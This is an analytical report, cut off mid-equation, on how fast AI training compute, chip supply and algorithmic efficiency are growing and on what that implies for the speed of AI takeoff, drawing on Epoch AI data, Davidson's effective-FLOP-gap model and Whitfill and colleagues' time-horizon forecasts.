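# Compute Growth and the Speed of AI Takeoff

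## What compute growth and takeoff mean, and how fast compute is growing

Compute is the computing work that goes into building and running artificial intelligence. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has a large economic effect to AI that matches, and then surpasses, people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens.

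Two questions connect compute growth and takeoff. The first is whether AI ability grows quickly when training compute does, and by how much a year. The second is whether, if compute began to grow much faster than it does now, the likely cause would be that AI had already sped up the economy.

The first question is what a model can do given the FLOP used to make it. The second is who pays for the FLOP, and out of what income. Answering one doesn't answer the other. Each tenfold increase in compute might add a great deal of ability while compute itself grows only as fast as today's investors will finance. Or a boom could fill data centers with chips that add little to what models can do. If more compute makes AI much more capable and the economy funds much more compute, there is a feedback loop in which better AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips make better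 AI.

### What the compute goes to

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.1 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would take just under five months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

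Besides the final training run, developers need experiment compute to test ideas and inference compute to run trained models, whether for customers or for their own research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, and that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments. So the training compute of a released model, which has the longest record, is only a small part of the compute its developer uses.

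The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in existence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of such chips. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The total includes every chip delivered, without subtracting retired ones, but this matters little when most chips are under two years old. It overstates how much compute is running at any moment because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

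AI progress comes from better methods as well as hardware. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as better algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that the base year's methods needed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

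### Factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

People quote compute growth as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time, and it is easy to misjudge one against another. An OOM is a factor of ten, so growth in OOMs a year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. Growth of 5× a year is therefore 0.699 OOMs a year. A doubling is 0.301 OOMs, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 divided by the OOMs a year, which gives 5.2 months for growth of 5× a year.

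OOMs are convenient because they add where factors multiply. A quantity that grows 5× every year is a straight line when plotted in OOMs, because its growth rate is constant however large the absolute numbers become. "Fast compute growth" can therefore mean the present rate of 0.7 OOM a year, which is fast compared with almost any other industry, or an increase in that rate. The report's first question concerns both meanings, while the second concerns only an increase in the rate.

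### Takeoff in ability and takeoff in economic effect

Takeoff speed is usually measured from an economic milestone to a level of AI ability, but the economy and AI ability can change at different rates.

A takeoff in ability would show up in tests of what models can do. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Another is the time horizon, used by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. A takeoff in economic effect would show up in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or in a large component of it.

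AI ability could increase well before economic output does. A developer might have models that outperform its own researchers for a year or more while other businesses are still rewriting their procedures, waiting on regulators, or short of the physical equipment needed to apply the new ideas. GWP would barely change in that time. Conversely, existing models could spread through the economy and raise output for years with little new ability at the frontier. A forecast of fast takeoff is hard to assess until its author says which of the two they mean. Economic takeoff matters more to the question of what drives compute, because chips cost money.

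### The parts of effective compute

Effective compute for a training run is the product of three quantities: the dollars spent on the run, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the methods relative to the base year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In OOMs a year,

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth from algorithmic progress.

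Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used the same three parts in *The longest training run*. The sum is true by definition, so it can't settle arguments about causes. It does help show where people disagree, because anyone who expects effective compute to grow faster has to say which term will rise.

The first two terms add up to the growth in training compute itself. The first is growth in the cost of frontier training runs, which the dashboard gives as 3.5× a year, or 0.54 OOM. The second is growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, and found that this ratio grew 1.49× a year (90% interval 1.36× to 1.66×), or 0.17 OOM, between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The two terms sum to 0.71 OOM a year, close to the measured 0.70 for training compute.

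The match is closer than the data justify. The training compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Chip performance per dollar also grew unevenly, rising only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. And the chip figure covers everything the industry bought, at specified peak speeds, whereas the identity strictly requires the speeds achieved by the chips used for training. An older Epoch AI estimate of 1.35× a year for hardware would lower the sum to 0.67, or about 4.7× a year, which is still comfortably consistent with the training trend. The broad proportions still seem reliable, with spending supplying roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute and better chips the rest.

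The third term is the least certain. The dashboard gives no rate for algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI used 3× a year in its work on training time, with an interval of 2× to 6×. Multiplying this by the 5× annual growth in training compute gives about 15× annual growth in effective compute, or 1.2 OOM, with a range of 10× to 30×.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Period |
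| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | since 2020 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | current trend |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | historic rate |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2.1 years | 0.15 | since 2020 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | since 2024 |

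### How solid the fivefold figure is

Epoch AI reports a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year around the fivefold trend. Longer records give similar rates. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4× a year, while the regression results on the same page show 4.7×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1× for the most notable models over the same period. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about a billion times as much less than 13 years later, which averages out to 5.1× a year. The growth rate has stayed steady through several generations of chips and a complete change in who was paying for training.

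The trend is least certain for the recent past because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run it lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the biggest in November 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. There is no public estimate of a run that size, so the trend for 2026 is partly extrapolation.

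Indirect evidence suggests that the growth trend in training compute has not broken. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed growth in compute spending of 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, on either side of the 3.5× for training costs. But these figures cover whole companies. A lab could quadruple its compute but put most of the increase into inference or experiments, and its largest training run would then grow more slowly.

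### The world's stock of chips

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The dashboard's figure of 2.5× a year is the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not in the compute stock, which is the total accumulated over time. If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too, but when sales growth changes, the stock's growth takes time to adjust.

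That lag explains most of the spread in published figures. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, when buyers rushed for H100s after ChatGPT's release, and about 2.5× a year from 2024 on. Its earlier estimate, with data up to January 2026, put growth in "computing capacity" at 3.3× a year since 2022. Epoch AI fitted that trend to quarterly sales, so it included the 2023 surge. The total stock tripled in 2025. Suppose it grew from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, an addition of 13.3 million. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock will end the year at about 53 million, growth of 2.7×.

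The newest figure fits that arithmetic. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. Sales show signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the accounts.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer can raise training compute by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into these three factors and found that chip speed rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and training time 1.53×. On a log scale, longer runs account for about a third of the total growth. (They fall under spending in the identity above, since a run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much.) Their share looks closer to a fifth in more recent data, with training time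 growing about 1.4× a year since 2020 and compute growing about 5× a year.

This source of growth has a limit because a training run is locked into the chips and methods available when it starts. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting later gives it better chips and methods but less time to use them. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique of the 2022 report, sets out the calculation. If the deadline is T, the start date is S, and efficiency at the start is H(S), the run achieves (T − S) × H(S) per dollar of hardware. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, this product is greatest when the run's length, T − S, is 1/g.

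With hardware improving 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, the combined growth rate g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. At that length, delaying the start by a month loses about 12% of the training time and gains about 12% in efficiency, so starting earlier or later would not help. Epoch AI estimates that training runs on the current trend will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

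The reliability of the limit depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which supplies nearly four fifths of g. The best run would last about 12 months if algorithms improved 2× a year, and under six months if they improved 6×. *The longest training run*, the 2022 version of the model, gave 14 to 15 months because it assumed slower software progress. It also gave 2.5 months for a case that included budget growth, on the reasoning that a developer who waits will have more money to spend. Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of its main estimate, since with some engineering effort a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. That seems right, but it also weakens the model's assumption that a run can't change after it starts. If developers can also adopt better methods midway, the case for stopping at nine months is weaker.

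If training runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, growth in training compute will fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites, but either approach would require more chips at once. Frontier labs can expand faster than the world's chip supply only as long as they can keep taking a larger share of it.

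## The view that ability rises in step with compute

Effective compute in the largest training runs grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year. Calculating a takeoff time from that rate also requires knowing how many OOMs separate AI that has a large economic effect from AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Tom Davidson estimated that gap in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and based a takeoff forecast on it.

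In Davidson's model, algorithms improve mainly through researchers' labor. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute. In their model, halving compute growth therefore also halves growth in AI capabilities.

### Takeoff time as distance divided by speed

Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating and could finish the necessary engineering and reorganization within a year if they made it a priority. Enough chips must also exist to run all the copies of the AI. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might account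 for it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. World GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labor, so automating 20% of the work would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

This is a takeoff in ability, since a milestone counts even if nobody deploys the systems. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that the ability milestones would be about three years apart, but that AI would take around ten years to go from actually doing 20% of the work to doing more than 95%.

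Davidson calls the distance between the milestones the effective FLOP gap. It measures how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks than AI that can do 20%. The best guess in the Open Philanthropy report is 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times as much, with anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Dividing the gap by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run gives the length of takeoff.

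To get a speed, Davidson started with a toy model in which only human investment drives progress, as if companies built AI for demonstrations and never put it to work. It covers the period after investors and governments have woken up to what AI could be worth, and it has four sources of growth:

- Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, which is 0.1 OOM a year.
- FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, for another 0.1 OOM.
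- Software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, or 0.14 OOM a year.
- Developers put a growing share of the world's chips into the largest training run, which adds roughly 0.3 OOM a year until the share cannot rise any further.

Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first and about 0.4 OOM a year once the share of chips reaches its cap. In the best-guess case, the rising share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, and the other three take about eight years at 0.4 OOM a year. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years, because the rising share would cover half of it. Narrowing the gap therefore shortens takeoff more than proportionally.

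Davidson then ran a fuller simulation. Modeling human investment more carefully and adding bottlenecks lengthened the estimated takeoff from eight years to about 12. Including the feedback from AI speeding up research and raising GDP shortened it to about five. Finally, he ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 random draws of the inputs, discarding draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about three years.

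| Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, software and hardware research only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Monte Carlo, whole economy, lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own probabilities, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The third row lowers Davidson's median requirement for training AI that can do everything from 10³⁶ FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, to 10³¹. This requirement affected takeoff speed more than any other input, and the gap had the second-largest effect. The requirement also limits the gap, which cannot be wider than the distance from present systems to AI that can do everything. Davidson's probabilities are more spread out than the simulation's because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability, which would speed takeoff up, and for delays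 in gathering data and deploying AI, which would slow it down.

### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

No one has measured the gap, and Davidson called the evidence weak. Several arguments went into the 4 OOMs:

- **A ceiling.** If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and a 300-fold scale-up of the best models of the time (to about 10²⁷) would not have been enough for 20% of tasks, the gap must be under 9 OOMs.
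- **Earlier models.** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which makes 5 OOMs.
- **Benchmarks.** Extrapolated trends had large language models solving some language benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less compute than others. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the real gap should be larger.
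- **Brains.** People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. Extending that "heroically", as Davidson put it, a tenfold bigger brain would add 120 points, which seems like enough to cross the gap. A model ten times the size might need 100 times the training compute, for a gap of 2 OOMs.
- **Reorganizing work.** The tasks in a job are tangled together, so AI that can take over a fifth of them without years of restructuring may not be far from AI that can take over the lot. This argues for a smaller gap.
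- **Long tasks.** Suppose AI can learn 20% of tasks from training in which it works for a few seconds on each example, but needs months on each example to learn the full set. Going from 10 seconds an example to one month is a factor of about 5 OOMs, so the gap would be more than 5 OOMs.

The most detailed objection comes from *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review that rates the gap as a high-severity problem. The reviewer says that several of these arguments address the wrong question. The gap runs from the economically useful task that is easiest for a machine to the one that is hardest, whereas the compute needed to go from beginner to champion at Go covers only the range within one task. That range can overstate the gap, since only the very best players earn a living from Go, or greatly understate it, since AI passed the whole human range in some fields before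 it had entered others.

The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines his estimates. The brain argument and the benchmark argument both give lower bounds, because each leaves out variation that would widen the gap. Davidson should use the highest of these bounds, but he seems to have averaged them. Some could even add up. If language tasks span more than 4 OOMs, and tasks that need reinforcement learning require another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement learning task could be more than 8 OOMs apart.

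I think this criticism mostly succeeds.

Davidson conceded part of it in the companion post, acknowledging that the arguments from brains treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore the possibility that AI has a large comparative advantage at some tasks. Correcting for this points to a gap wider than 4 orders of magnitude and a slower takeoff. The reviewer still expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did, arguing that some new trick in prompting or architecture might bring full automation within a few years, a possibility that a smooth model of effective compute cannot represent.

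Surprisingly, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a narrower gap in the simulation makes takeoff shorter but also makes it end later. In Davidson's runs, narrowing the gap shortened takeoff by two years and delayed full automation by three. This happens because a narrower gap puts the 20% milestone closer to full automation, so AI starts helping with research later.

A stranger result is that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones, because the code computes the levels below 20% from the same two inputs. If the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and the 20% milestone stays at 10³², the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵. Investors in the simulation then wake up about two and a half years sooner. The link is defensible, since tasks that are spread out above 20% may be spread out below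 it as well, but it is an assumption about how compute requirements are distributed across tasks, and it moves the dates by years.

### The same division at today's speed

Davidson's speeds turned out to be too low. Effective compute in the toy model grew by at most 0.7 OOM a year, but Epoch AI measures that much growth in training compute alone, before any gain from algorithms. Davidson also cautiously assumed that algorithmic efficiency had recently doubled every 2.5 years, although measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. An improvement of 3× a year is a doubling every 7.6 months.

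At 1.2 OOMs a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes 3.3 years to cross. This is close to the Monte Carlo median, although the calculation includes no simulated boost from AI automation beyond whatever is already in the trends. A gap of 1 OOM would take ten months, and a gap of 8 OOMs would take nearly seven years.

The growth rate of effective training compute is uncertain, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) puts recent growth at about 10× a year, a little below the 15× used here. For algorithms alone, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that agree closely, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 6 to 8 months, a gain of 3× to 4× a year. Other estimates differ much more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of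 only about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute, OOMs a year | Years to cross 1 OOM | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 3× | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
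| 16× (MIRI, low end) | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 60× (MIRI, high end) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The bottom two rows probably overstate the speed. MIRI's figure tracks the model that reaches a given level of ability with the least compute, and followers can reduce the compute needed for an existing level faster than leaders advance the frontier. Even with those rows included, the size of the gap affects takeoff time more than the speed does. Going from 1.6× to 60× divides the takeoff time by less than three, whereas going from a gap of 1 OOM to one of 8 multiplies it by eight.

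Davidson's best guesses also imply dates, since they put the 20% milestone at 10³² FLOP and the 100% milestone at 10³⁶, both in 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved 3× a year over the five years from 2020, that is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 algorithms. If that figure grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, the largest training runs would pass the first milestone around the start of 2028 and the second in 2031. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar answer by updating the simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's settings originally gave 2040 for full automation, that both compute and algorithms then grew faster than expected, and that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both exercises check only the speed of progress, not whether 10³² and 10³⁶ are the right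 thresholds.

The present speed may not last through a takeoff either. Training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, while the computing power of chips sold grows by 0.4. The difference of 0.3 comes from longer training runs and from frontier developers taking a bigger share of the chips. Davidson expected the rising share to contribute about that much until it could rise no further. If training compute slowed to the pace of chip sales and algorithms kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 OOM a year, and 4 OOMs would take four and a half years. But this estimate assumes that slower compute growth wouldn't slow algorithmic progress.

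### Why algorithms might slow down with compute

Whitfill and colleagues drop Davidson's milestones and work with METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Call this Y. Let C be training compute, E experiment compute, and A the algorithmic multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute. Their first equation is

Y = F(AC).

It means only that time horizon depends on effective compute in some way. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes where better algorithms come from, using a standard model of research from growth economics:

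dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β both positive.

The parameter λ measures how strongly more experiment compute speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β grows, so researchers need more and more experiment compute to keep improving them at the same rate.

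This leads to a steady state. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate settles where the two keep pace:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Algorithmic progress therefore depends in the long run on how fast experiment compute grows. If E stayed constant, even at a high level, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage every year.

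Near the steady state, the equation implies that half of any deviation disappears in a time equal to the doubling time of experiment compute divided by λ. If experiment compute grows 5× a year, that is about five months for λ = 1 and ten months for λ = 0.5, consistent with the paper's remark that adjustment takes months. If compute growth halved, adjustment would take twice as long, rather than slightly longer as the paper suggests, so algorithms could keep benefiting from the earlier growth for a year or more.

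The next step links algorithms to time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Differentiating the first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Now suppose training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute. Substituting the steady state for the growth of A gives

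growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

So far, γ could change as models get bigger. The paper then adds that time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew at a steady exponential rate. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too, which makes F a power law. Time horizon growth then equals compute growth times a constant.

"Half" here refers to growth in OOMs, so halving growth of 5× a year gives about 2.2× a year. The doubling time of the time horizon would then go from seven months to 14. By the same formula, a burst of compute growth at 25× a year would cut the doubling time to three and a half months. The paper's estimates are 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, so the constant is about 0.9 and time horizon grows nearly as fast as compute.

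The weak point is that compute growth has varied little, so nobody has observed what happens to time horizons when it halves or doubles. Two straight lines on a log plot would look the same if algorithms improved with the number of researchers or just with time. The causal claim comes from the second equation, not from this record. If algorithms instead improved 3× a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would take 0.35 OOM off a total of 1.2, and time horizon growth would fall by about 30% rather than 50%.

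This difference affects how long it takes to cross Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs. If growth in training compute slows to 0.4 OOM a year, the growth rate of chip sales, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows by less than 0.7 OOM a year and the crossing takes about six years. It takes four and a half years if only compute growth slows, and 3.3 years if the present trend continues.

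### A test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on log scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

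A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation (R² = 0.906) that remained after removing the average for each combination of model family and benchmark. The points leveled off somewhat at the top, where more compute improved performance less than the line predicted.

Part of the leveling off may come from how Meta trained the models. It used the same text for the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the extra compute went entirely into size. Developers usually increase data and size together, which uses compute more efficiently. The paper adjusts for this by estimating the least compute that could have reached the same training error, using a published formula that predicts the error from a model's size and data. Replacing actual compute with this estimate raised R² to 0.949.

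The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it supports only the first equation. Comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show whether experiment compute is what improves algorithms, and the halving result depends on that claim. The paper doesn't call the evidence decisive, since it comes from two model families and there is some sign of diminishing returns. Both families also date from 2024 and lack the reasoning training of later frontier models.

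The same slope can be used to estimate algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth of time horizons by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. This comes to about 3.5× a year, close to the usual estimate of 3×, and unlike many estimates it includes improvements made after the initial training. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.9× to 37×.

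### What a compute slowdown would cost

The forecast is for a world in which compute growth slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives one reason to expect this. A developer spending up to $1 billion can buy chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. As budgets grow, work on each further increase has to start earlier.

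Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and projected it to 2030 from OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in the press. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. In this projection, compute follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

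AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. One-week tasks at 50% reliability, which come sooner, are delayed by only about two years. Harder milestones are delayed more because most of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. Letting γ fall as compute rises slightly improved the fit to Llama and Qwen, to an R² of 0.972, and lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Such a large change from a small improvement in fit suggests that the exact dates deserve little confidence. The forecast also starts from the seven-month doubling time, and time horizons have grown faster than that since 2024. The more robust result is that a slowdown hardly affects the next few years but causes long delays after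 that.

### Algorithms that need scale

Experiments on small models also provide evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute, without relying on an equation for research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the remaining ones added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

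*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the MIT FutureTech group behind the paper, attributes most of the decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that help more as models get bigger. The apparent progress in algorithms may therefore be largely the result of training bigger models with a few ideas that work better at scale.

Davidson's reviewer had made a similar point in 2023 about the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which today's language models use. In the 2021 scaling laws the reviewer cites, the transformer's advantage grows as training compute to the power of 0.18. By that rule, a transformer trained on 10²⁴ FLOP matches an LSTM trained on about ten times as much, and at Grok 4's scale the advantage is about 30 times. Extending the rule that far is speculative, but the growing advantage shows why measurements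 on small models can miss most algorithmic progress.

This gives the compute view a second mechanism. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress because researchers run fewer experiments. If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, slower compute growth also delays the gains from ideas developers already have. However, someone still had to invent the transformer, which no amount of scaling up LSTMs would have produced.

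### Level or growth rate

Economists can give compute a central role without making ability growth proportional to compute growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long agreements to restrain AI could hold. In its model, the pace of capability growth depends on research compute raised to a power ε. With ε = 1/2, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Installed compute doubles every six months in the model, so it quadruples every year and research capacity doubles.

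The two forms lead to different predictions. If a developer's compute suddenly quadruples and then returns to its old growth rate, the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model jumps to a higher path and then grows no faster than before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, progress stays twice as fast as it would have been. If compute stops growing, time horizon growth dwindles in the first model, while capability in the second keeps advancing at least as fast as before. Steady exponential growth in compute produces steady exponential growth in time horizon in the first model and accelerating capability in the second.

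Some of this is a matter of units. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures capability on a scale from fully automated coding (0) to outperforming top experts in every field (1), and nobody knows how that scale maps onto task length. The steady trend in time horizons from 2019 to 2025 fits the proportional form more naturally. The other form's value of ε is a calibration, and that form concerns a stage of AI development for which there is no such record.

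### Whether experiment compute is the limit

The proportional result depends mainly on the assumption that experiment compute limits algorithmic progress and research labor doesn't. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. They adopted the assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they regard the model as valid only until such a feedback loop begins.

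An appendix to their paper relaxes the assumption by letting research depend on both experiment compute and human labor. The result does not change if staff grows in step with compute, and they think this is plausible because the same investment pays for both. They also consider the case where staff keeps growing and only compute growth slows, using estimates for OpenAI that give labor a weight of 0.67 in research and compute 0.33, with staff growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

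Giving labor two thirds of the weight changes little because staff has grown slowly. Even with the larger weight, staff growth of 1.6× a year contributes only about an eighth of the growth in time horizon when compute grows 5× a year. The rest comes from compute, directly through bigger training runs and indirectly through experiments.

That reassurance holds only while humans do the research. If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.2× a year, then with the same weights, research labor would have to grow about 8× a year to keep time horizons on their old trend, which is faster than any company can hire. AI agents might supply that labor, since developers can run more copies as chips and algorithms improve. If they did, compute growth could slow without ability growth slowing too.

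The weights are also shaky. They come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which warns that the data and assumptions in this debate are weaker than most people realize. A fixed-weight mixture also assumes a particular degree of substitution between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate that degree in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Even if the two substitute poorly, more labor could still help a great deal for a while. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson works through a case in which compute is a bottleneck, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers still speeds up software progress about 30-fold before the shortage of compute stops further gains.

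## The view that fast compute growth buys only steady gains

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in time horizon. On many other measures of AI performance, each tenfold increase in compute adds about as much as the last one, or somewhat less. If those measures are the right ones, compute can grow fivefold every year while ability improves only at a steady pace, and maintaining that pace requires spending that multiplies every year.

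### What ten times the compute does to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the run.

The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

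L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

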